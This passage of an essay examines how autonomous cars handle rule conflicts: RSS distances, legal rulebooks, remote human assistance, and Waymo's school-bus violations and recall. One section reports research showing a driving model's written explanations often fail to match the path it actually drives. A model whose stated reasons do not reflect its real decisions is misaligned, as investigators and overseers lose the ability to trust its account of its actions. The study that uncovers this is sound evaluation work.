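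The safe gap also depends on the lead car's assumed maximum braking. If the assumed maximum is 8 m/s² but the car brakes at 10, the gap can be 1.5 metres too short. Assuming that the car could stop instantly would raise the safe gap to almost 24 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, because these values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

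Once someone has set the model's numbers, engineers can prove claims about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that cars following RSS do not collide along their direction of travel. Proof is attractive because road testing is slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a system was a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. But the proof holds only while other drivers behave as the model assumes and the sensors work.

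RSS has a similar formula for two cars driving towards each other, which applies to the taxi once it is in the oncoming lane. Suppose the taxi passes the van at 5 mph and a car comes the other way at 11 m/s. Both take half a second to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time. The taxi then brakes at 4 m/s² and the other car at 3, since under RSS the car on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. They need about 32 metres between them to stop in time. But in the nine seconds the taxi needs to get past, it travels about 20 metres and the other car about 100. To avoid making anyone brake, the taxi therefore needs about 120 metres of empty lane before it pulls out.

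With 60 metres in view, then, the taxi could pull out safely by the RSS standard and still force an oncoming driver to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a careful driver may sometimes make others slow down, because a car that never did so when changing lanes would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and calls this distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The formula cannot determine whether forcing an oncoming cyclist to brake outside a school is assertive or aggressive.

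The model also addresses blame, which is narrower than harm. In one example, a car with a green light approaches a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. The car may keep its normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. That seems fair for an adult, but many people would expect more of a driver who sees a six-year-old at the kerb. RSS allows different assumptions for different road users, but someone has to decide to treat children differently.

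### Gerdes and the existing social contract

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, thinks society has already made the most important of these decisions. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes work with Ford that began with the company's policy of always following the law. The researchers wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated driving, and when a car could ethically break a traffic rule.

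Over more than a century, the traffic code, appeal court decisions and the instructions that judges give to juries have built up what Gerdes calls a social contract. Drivers owe one another a duty of care, and they meet it by following traffic law except when they have to break it to avoid a collision. A car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because other cars are speeding.

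Under Gerdes's principle, a car that can't avoid a collision should try to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. In a nuTonomy test, Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car needed about 13 metres to stop. The vehicle in the car's own lane was driving the wrong way. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the other lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Gerdes's principle gives the second result, which protects the driver who did nothing wrong, as the German ethics commission also wanted, but makes the crash harder.

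Gerdes's proposal has an advantage over a ranking that engineers write themselves, because legislatures and courts already have the authority to set those priorities. The proposal is less helpful with the parked van. The taxi can stop behind the van without hitting anything, so the exception for avoiding a collision does not apply, and the taxi has to wait unless local law has a separate exception for obstructions.

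Where the law provides an exception to a rule, engineers can code it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of ways to do this, describes a system with layers of exceptions. Its base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows it in order to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The software can then distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. But engineers still have to decide whether a van with its hazard lights on counts as stalled, and what speed and distance are cautious. In everyday driving, police officers and courts handle much of this vagueness by ignoring sensible breaches of the law. A company that promises always to follow the law cannot rely on that leniency, and its cars may wait where nobody would have blamed a human for going round.

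### Learning to count other people's risk

Engineers can also specify a goal and let software learn how to reach it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and learns which ones lead to the most reward. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) rewarded a driving program for speed, comfort and progress, and separately limited how much risk it could create.

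They defined risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its likely harm, which depends on the speeds and masses involved. The "ethical" version of the program weighs the average risk to everyone, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone might suffer. A "selfish" version weighs only the risk to the car itself, and a "standard" version weighs none of these.

Li and Okhrin trained the programs in a simulator on 1,300 real traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in six American cities, then tested them on 75 new scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard program created a mean risk to others of 0.398. At the strictest risk limit, the selfish version reduced this to 0.099 and the ethical version to 0.071. The ethical version also had the lowest risk to the car itself, at 0.029 compared with 0.082 for the standard program. At the loosest limit, however, the selfish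 version protected its own car slightly better than the ethical version did.

In one test scene, which resembles the blocked lane, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard program tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while the ethical version stayed behind the cyclist.

These are large improvements, but they come from favourable conditions. Li and Okhrin assumed the car accurately detects everyone around it. They calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths those people actually took in the recordings, with some random error added. Nobody has that information on a real street. The standard program also used a simpler training method. When Li and Okhrin just subtracted the ethical cost from that program's reward, its risk to others fell to 0.158, so much of the gain came from counting other people's risk at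 all.

The work supports the view that people can make moral choices beforehand, because Li and Okhrin chose what the program would count and how much weight to give it. They treated all road users equally, for example, and say that a designer who wanted to protect cyclists more could change the weights. But the program's behavior in a particular street is learned, so engineers have to test it to find out what it will do.

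### Driving models that give reasons in words

The newest driving models depend even less on written rules. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that takes in camera images and produces a short written explanation, such as that it is slowing for a pedestrian, then a path for the next six seconds. In difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It also ran fast enough for road tests in a city.

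NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use in August 2026, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. Alpamayo 2 Edge followed in November, and 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声：她不一样，她懂显卡 ( bushi )，她懂端到端！* describes it as an end-to-end model that combines causal reasoning with path planning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses the problem of running such models quickly on the car's own computer.

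A model that explained its driving in plain language would make accidents involving learned systems easier to investigate, but only if the explanation were the real reason for its driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models by rewriting the explanation while leaving the camera images alone. They might replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the way was clear. If the explanation guided the driving, the path should have changed a great deal. In Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive model, the most effective kind of rewriting moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did.

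The researchers also compared what the models wrote with their paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure is rough, because a car that moves right to pass a truck and then returns to its lane may end up on neither side. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection, so the mismatch is not inevitable. But after a collision, an investigator could not assume that Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described why the car had moved.

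Written reasoning may not be necessary for good driving. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small, camera-only model that trained in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. In a driving simulator, it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which write out their reasoning.

None of these models is built from explicit rules like those in a rulebook. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo learns to reproduce reference explanations and paths. Its standards come from examples that people chose, and no engineer can find a file containing the rule for solid lines. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA has not released the 80,000 hours of driving data behind Alpamayo 1, so outsiders cannot inspect the examples either.

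Engineering rules can still constrain such a model. RSS does not depend on how the planner works, so a company could let a learned model propose a path and use separate software to reject any path that breaks the safe distance. Rulebooks allow something similar. Censi and colleagues suggest learning lower rules, such as how much clearance local drivers expect, while people write the top safety rules by hand. In such a car, people set the limits in advance but leave the judgement within them to the model. The training data alone might determine whether the taxi waits or edges out as soon as it can.

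### Cases nobody wrote down

One objection to any list of rules is that people cannot codify morality. Censi and colleagues' approach partly answers this, because it doesn't require engineers to write a separate rule for every situation. A rulebook scores outcomes, so a general rule against injuring people covers a class crossing the road, a runaway pram and a mattress falling off a lorry, even if nobody anticipated them. The number of rules also looks manageable. In 2019 nuTonomy's Level 4 software used about 15, and the company's engineers estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

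This reply works when the rules measure what matters. When a police officer and a teacher give the taxi opposite signals, waiting and crossing might both score zero for injury, and the planner would then choose based on the solid line or the delay, which have little to do with the problem. A rulebook produces an answer in every situation, including those its designers never imagined, but nothing in the answer shows when the rules have failed to measure what matters.

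Engineers can fix some failures that look like a lack of judgement. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only a short way ahead obeys the rules until it is beside the truck, when it can no longer avoid breaking one. The researchers trained a planner to react as soon as the sign comes within sensor range and return to its lane in time. An autonomous taxi needs the same foresight before it starts to pass a van.

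Other situations call for a different ranking. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, points out that an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above keeping to its side of the road. At a crowded junction, where hesitation confuses people, it may matter more that they can tell what a car will do. Engineers can write a ranking for each situation, but they then have to list the situations in advance and make sure the software recognises them, which brings back some of the difficulty that general rules were meant to avoid.

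### Who ranks the rules

A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues consider this a strength, because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. But a car has to do something when two unranked rules conflict. In nuTonomy's process, developers keep adding priorities until the order is complete. They can also give two rules equal rank and add up the violations, using weights to set how much each counts. If the law does not rank clearance and the solid line, a developer will, perhaps without noticing that the choice moves risk from the van driver to a cyclist.

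People who favour engineering rules mostly agree that the choice of rules should not be left to developers. Censi and colleagues write that priorities about safety and liability should come from national and global regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in RSS, and Gerdes relies on existing law. By their own reasoning, a public body has to approve the rules that distribute risk, even if a company has written them well.

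Much of this approval is currently missing. The new United Nations regulations leave such details largely to manufacturers and local traffic law, which rarely specifies how long a car should wait behind a van or how many metres of empty lane it needs to pass. Defenders can reply that this is a failure of regulation, and that putting a person in the car would not fix it because a safety operator would have no public mandate either. The reply is good, but governments have yet to create a process for approving these settings. Software recalls are no substitute, because they deal with safety defects. A taxi that regularly makes oncoming cyclists brake may never injure one, so the regulator may never have a reason to examine the setting.

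## The case for asking a person only when the rules run out

A rulebook determines what the taxi behind the van does, whether or not its rules fit the situation. The middle view is meant to correct that weakness without requiring a human driver. The automated driving system drives, and it consults a person when it is unsure what is going on or could continue only by breaking a rule. At the school gate, the taxi would stop behind the van, send its camera views to a remote assistant, and go round if the assistant agreed.

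Asking a person only when the rules run out accepts that nobody can write a rule for every case, but involves a person only in the cases the rules don't settle. A car in an awkward urban situation can usually wait, so the person can have ten seconds to study a stationary scene and think, which a driver with a child in the road does not have. And if the car has to break a traffic rule, many people would want a named person to have made that decision. German law already provides for a similar role, the technical supervisor.

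A brief consultation may still fall short of human control. Philosophers have proposed a test for that.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Scholars and policymakers widely accepted the phrase before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely enough that engineers could design for it. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first requirement, because they can see the reason to help but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio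 and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the machine.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it meets this condition depends on what it would do if things were different. For example, image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a taxi that goes round any van with its hazard lights on may be right on most mornings, but it will also pull out beside a van whose driver has just started the engine.

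The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. With a machine, the outcome may trace back to an engineer or a manager who was nowhere near the street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that a person can be present and able to intervene without being in control, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

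A system can satisfy both conditions and still pursue bad aims. The test can show whether consulting a person adds anything, but it doesn't favour the middle view over engineering rules, since a good rulebook whose authors are known might also pass.

### One question about one camera view

Suppose the taxi sends a remote assistant one picture and one question, "Is this van parked?" The assistant sees the hazard lights and the empty driver's seat and clicks "yes." The assistant then moves on to another car, and the taxi pulls out.

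The assistant's answer depends only on whether the van is parked. If a teacher had begun leading a class across the road in front of it, the correct answer would still have been yes. The children's safety would be the most important consideration in the street, but it would not change the answer, and only the taxi's software could respond to them. The assistant has given the software better information without making a moral judgement.

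A broader question would be better. If the assistant can see live video from every side and can tell the taxi to wait for the class, the assistant's answer depends on the children. But the assistant then needs more time, some knowledge of local traffic law, and the authority to keep a paying passenger waiting.

The company can trace a "yes" to the assistant who clicked it, but that assistant may not be the person mainly responsible for a crash. An assistant who carelessly called a queuing van parked would bear some responsibility for what followed. But if the answer was right and the taxi then hit a child who stepped out from behind the van, responsibility would lie mainly with whoever wrote the question and decided that a parked van was reason enough to pass. The assistant did not choose the taxi's speed or its distance from the van, and may not have known that "yes" would send the taxi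 into the oncoming lane.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar problem for airline pilots, who normally defer to automatic collision-avoidance systems in an emergency. Pilots ought to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they should, but they rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks impossible. Similarly, a remote assistant would need to know at least what the car will do after each possible answer.

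### Changing the rule, departing from it or asking someone

An assistant who sends the taxi over the solid line sets aside a traffic rule, but there are other ways to get the same result. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an independent group of 14 experts advising the European Commission, considers three options for cases where a vehicle perhaps should not follow a rule: change the rule, let the vehicle depart from it, or hand the choice to a human.

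The group's cautious recommendation is to "consider" revising traffic rules and "investigate" exceptions. Published versions word the exceptions differently. *Regulating Driverless Cars*, by POLIS, a network of European cities and regions, has "exceptions to non-compliance", which makes little sense. Slides by Mladenović (2021), a member of the group, have "exceptions to compliance", which is presumably what the group meant.

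At the blocked lane, changing the rule would mean letting every driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary obstruction, as some places already do. This option has the most public authority, but legislators have to foresee the obstruction. Letting the vehicle depart from the rule is quicker, but the software would have to compare the danger of obeying with the danger of disobeying. Unless a regulator approved the exception, the company would in effect be exempting itself from the law.

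Handing the choice to a human suits the remaining cases, which are too unusual to legislate for and too serious to leave to a company's software. A car with a driver could return control to that driver, but a driverless taxi has to contact a remote assistant. The options can also work together. If assistants approve the same manoeuvre outside the same school every morning, the council has good evidence that it should change the rule or move the loading bay.

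### Software that scores people's reasons

Engineers at Delft University of Technology have tried to build the tracking condition into the car. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) describe a software supervisor that checks whether the car's behaviour still fits the reasons of the people it affects. Before the trip, people choose whose reasons count and how to score them, but nobody watches the car or answers questions during the trip.

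The researchers simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road where the law forbids using the oncoming lane. At each moment, the software gives three parties a score between 0 (completely dissatisfied) and 1 (fully satisfied):

- The policymaker wants vehicles to keep to their lane. The score is 1 while the car does so, and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
- The cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the software multiplies a score for each. The safety score is 1 when the car is more than 8 metres away and falls as it gets closer. The comfort score starts to fall once the car has spent 5 seconds within that distance.
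- The driver, meaning the car's occupant, wants to arrive quickly. The score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After t seconds it is e^(−0.2(t − 10)), so an occupant who has been stuck for 15 seconds has a score of 0.37.

If any party's score drops below 0.7, the software plans a new path. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle by heavily penalizing any path through it, but it can temporarily lower that penalty when it replans.

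Without the supervisor, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist until 11.5 seconds into the run, when the driver's score fell below 0.7. It then overtook through the oncoming lane and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores of the cyclist and the policymaker fell during the manoeuvre, and afterwards all the scores returned to 1.

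The simulation shows how a car could detect that obeying a rule has begun to burden other people. But the car broke the law because of its occupant's wait, which had lasted less than 12 seconds. The policymaker's score is also lenient, since a car 1.5 metres into the oncoming lane still scores 0.74, above the threshold. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold cannot capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or the view over a hill. The supervisor also does not determine whose reasons should prevail when they conflict.

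A companion study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), examines that choice using software that compares four paths: staying behind the cyclist, or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. With the three parties weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but small changes in the weights could put a different path first. The formula penalises uneven weights to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. However, for any given set of weights, the penalty multiplies all four scores by the same number, so it cannot change which path scores highest unless one party has no weight, in which case every path scores zero.

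Most cyclists would not want a car to pass as close as possible, so the result is a reason to distrust the scores. The researchers point out that the software treats compliance as a matter of degree, while a police officer may think a car has either broken the rule or not.

Under the middle view, this kind of software would be more useful for deciding when to consult a person. When a score fell below the threshold, the car could ask a remote assistant for help before it considered using the oncoming lane. The assistant would then resolve the conflict, since the supervisor only detects it.

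### Eighteen experts and a double yellow line

A person asked to decide would not find it easy. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues in the Delft group interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and all but one were from the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law.

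After answering some general questions, the participants watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The oncoming lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid overtaking and no safe passing zone is in sight. The researchers asked the participants what would happen next and why.

Some participants expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, because developers program cars to obey the law. Others expected the occupant to lose patience and take the wheel, which nobody in a driverless taxi can do. At least six thought the car should overtake. They mentioned the drivers queuing behind it, the passenger's frustration, and the stress of cycling with a car following closely. Only one participant, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. A participant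 from Britain believed that overtaking would be legal there if the cyclist was riding below 10 mph.

Participants cited safety both for staying back, which avoids a risky manoeuvre, and for overtaking, which prevents a queue. In the general questions, four participants treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline. Another would let a car depart from the posted speed limit to match the surrounding traffic when that was safer, although Gerdes holds that a car may not speed just because others do.

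The researchers asked for predictions, and only some participants went on to say what the car ought to do, so the 17 to 1 result should not be read as a vote for overtaking. The study also did not include people chosen to speak for cyclists or the police. Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the answers: always put safety first, obey the law by default, and depart from it only in limited ways that keep everyone safe. Supporters of the middle view could accept all three, but the guidelines do not specify who should decide whether a departure is safe.

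If specialists disagree about a short video, remote assistants will disagree about the school street. One might send the taxi round the van after ten seconds, while another would make it wait until the children had gone in. A company that wants consistent answers will have to give its assistants rules written in advance, such as never approving a pass while children are on the pavement. The assistants would still use judgement in applying those rules and in noticing when they did not fit.

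### How seven companies use remote assistance

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote assistants, and his office later published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes a typical arrangement. According to its reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck sends a request when it meets something like an unusual road closure. A specialist gives information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. The table summarises all seven replies.

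| Company | When a person becomes involved | What the person can do | Can the vehicle refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck requests help | Give information or advice | Yes |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes a move outside its pre-approved behaviour | Approve the move or suggest another | Yes, and it can adjust or delay the move |
| Motional | The vehicle finds a situation ambiguous and proposes a plan | Approve the plan, suggest another path or direct the vehicle to stop | Yes |
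| Nuro | The vehicle meets an uncertain or unusual situation | Give limited, structured input | Yes |
| Tesla | The vehicle or a passenger requests help | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it | Not stated for advice |
| Waymo | The vehicle finds a situation ambiguous, even if it could proceed | Answer questions or suggest a path | Yes |
| Zoox | The vehicle requests help | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Yes |

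May Mobility's arrangement is closest to consulting a person before breaking a rule, because the vehicle requests approval for a kind of move that the company has not approved in advance. Motional's example resembles the blocked lane. Its car stops at a congested pick-up area and proposes a plan, and the assistant may suggest two lane changes to get round the blockage. Motional can then use the reviewed plans to train its software. The cases that need a person change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's requests in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, a drop the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance.

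Tesla goes beyond remote assistance by letting staff take direct control of a car, which its letter describes as a last resort for moving the car out of an awkward position. Staff can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but Waymo's letter states that nobody had used it outside training.

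Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But Tesla's letter describes only limits on remote commands, including a speed cap and a connection check, and does not state that the car rejects unsafe advice. The senator's office also doubts the companies' assurances because a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

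The car's power to refuse advice works best when the advice conflicts with something the car has detected. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. But the car often requests help because its software cannot determine something, such as whether the van is parked, and the software then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

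### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company can manage with so few because each exchange usually lasts only seconds, and the assistant can then take the next request from any car. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects to this, partly because of longer signal delays. For moral judgement, it matters more whether assistants know the local rules well enough to tell when to set one aside. Waymo trains them in those rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision, for a team in the United States. It also measures assistants' performance by correctness and handling time. Those measures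 are reasonable for a question about a parked van, but timing assistants could discourage them from taking an extra half-minute to watch the school gate.

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days.

None of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its internal manuals, its incident logs and its official ratio of assistants to vehicles. It argues that the raw number of requests is uninformative because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before anyone answers. A raw count would indeed mix cleanliness checks with decisions about crossing a line. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a service consults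 people rarely or depends on their judgement every day.

### When the car does not know it needs help

The most serious objection is that a car will not request help when its software makes a wrong decision with high confidence. Zoox told Markey that its staff are not "in the loop" until the car sends a request.

Engineers can reduce this problem with triggers that do not depend on the software's confidence. A car can check whether its planned path crosses a solid line, however the software interprets the van. It can send a request after it has stood still for 30 seconds, or before it overtakes anything outside a school at opening time. The Delft scores do not depend on confidence either, because they measure time and distance. Tesla also lets passengers request help, and a passenger may notice a teacher's raised hand that the software missed. But the passenger may be asleep, and a taxi on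 its way to a pick-up has no passenger.

A company can also make the triggers more sensitive, but this produces more needless requests. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 obstructions a day, of which 100 need human judgement. A trigger that catches 90 of the 100 and goes off for 5% of the others produces 585 requests and misses ten cases. A more sensitive trigger that catches 99 and goes off for 20% of the others misses one case but produces 2,079 requests. Only one request in 21 would then need judgement, and assistants who have approved the previous 20 without difficulty may approve that one too.

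No setting helps if the car fails to detect what matters. If its software does not recognise the stop sign that swings out from a school bus, it will treat driving past as legal and send no request. Testing before the trip might reveal the fault, and so might a person watching the road throughout.

Even a full count of requests would leave out those the cars should have sent but didn't. A company could estimate how many were missed by having people review a random sample of trips without requests. None of the seven replies includes such an estimate.

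The blocked lane is a favourable case for the middle view because the taxi can detect that it has stopped, that the line is solid and that time is passing, and it can wait safely for an answer. But if a child runs out from behind the van, there is no time to ask a person, and Waymo told Markey that it does not design its requests to help avoid collisions.

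## Schools: stopped buses and children in the road

When a school bus stops and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, American law requires other drivers to stop. The law is less specific about a line of cars outside a school that may be hiding a child. It sets a speed limit and leaves the rest to the driver's judgment. Waymo's cars have had trouble in both situations, and two federal agencies have opened investigations.

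Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that all 50 states require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, though their rules differ for wider roads. Texas drivers must stay stopped until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The rule leaves a driver almost nothing to weigh, so a car that breaks it has more likely misread the scene or followed faulty code than made a poor moral judgement.

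### The Atlanta video and Austin's bus cameras

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm. It had no safety operator on board.

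Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. If so, the car had a perception problem that a human driver there would partly have shared. But most people who see children getting off a school bus would know to stop even if they couldn't see the sign.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one video, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

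Using cameras on its buses, the Austin Independent School District had recorded 12 illegal passes by late October and 19 by the time its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), put the average at 1.5 a week since the school year began. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, a count that had risen to nine by January.

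In the Austin videos, some cars did not stop at all, and others passed one stop arm and then stopped abruptly beside the bus. Others stopped, waited a few seconds and drove around the bus. On 14 November a car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign.

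### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

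A car should stay still while a bus has its stop arm out, and it should not block a bus that is trying to leave. These rules conflict only if the software predicts that a bus with its stop arm out is trying to leave, which it normally isn't. Here the prediction was wrong, and it overrode the law because the software put the duty to clear the road above the duty to wait. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from ranking the duties in that order.

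In rulebook terms, Waymo's engineers had ranked two rules badly, and a prediction error exposed the mistake. They surely knew that a child's safety matters more than a bus's punctuality, and a human driver who shared their values would have waited, but their software did not reliably act on that ranking.

The fault affected cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off again, so it cannot explain the cars on camera that never stopped. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, although Austin alone had logged 19 violations by then. Perception errors may explain some of the other violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case, on 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant wrongly told a car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals.

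Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault that led to the recall on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. A more senior board decided on 2 December to file a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. They all stayed on the road because they already had the new software.

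People who trust engineering oversight can cite much of this in its favor. The company noticed a fault before anyone was hurt, traced it to a particular release and changed every car within eight weeks of the first known case. Nobody can correct human drivers all at once, because each has to learn the lesson separately. Austin's district sent more than 6,700 school bus citations to all kinds of drivers in the first months of the same school year. That figure doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse, since people drive far more miles in Austin than the cars do.

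The weak point was Waymo's testing before the release, which missed that a change to prediction had altered how the cars behaved at school buses. Waymo found out from incidents on the street.

### The request to stop at school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had not stopped, and Austin's school police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating".

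People at Waymo, not an automated driving system, made that decision. They had to weigh a risk to children against their passengers' journeys and the company's income, and they chose to keep running the service. It was a moral judgement, and more consequential than most that a driver makes, because it covered every Waymo journey in the city for more than eight hours of each school day.

Waymo had a reasonable case against a pause in November. Every car had received the software fix three days before the district's letter. The five violations that most alarmed the district came after Waymo announced the updates in a letter of 5 November, but all five happened by 14 November, while the company was still installing them, so they were weak evidence that the fix had failed. None of the cars had hit anyone. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to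 fix illegal school bus passing* that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Many passengers would have switched to human drivers during a pause, so if that advantage held around schools, a pause might have put some children in more danger.

But Waymo kept cars with a known fault on the road during school hours for more than two weeks after approving the fix. It could have kept each car off the road during those hours until that car had the new software, a much smaller restriction than the one the district later demanded.

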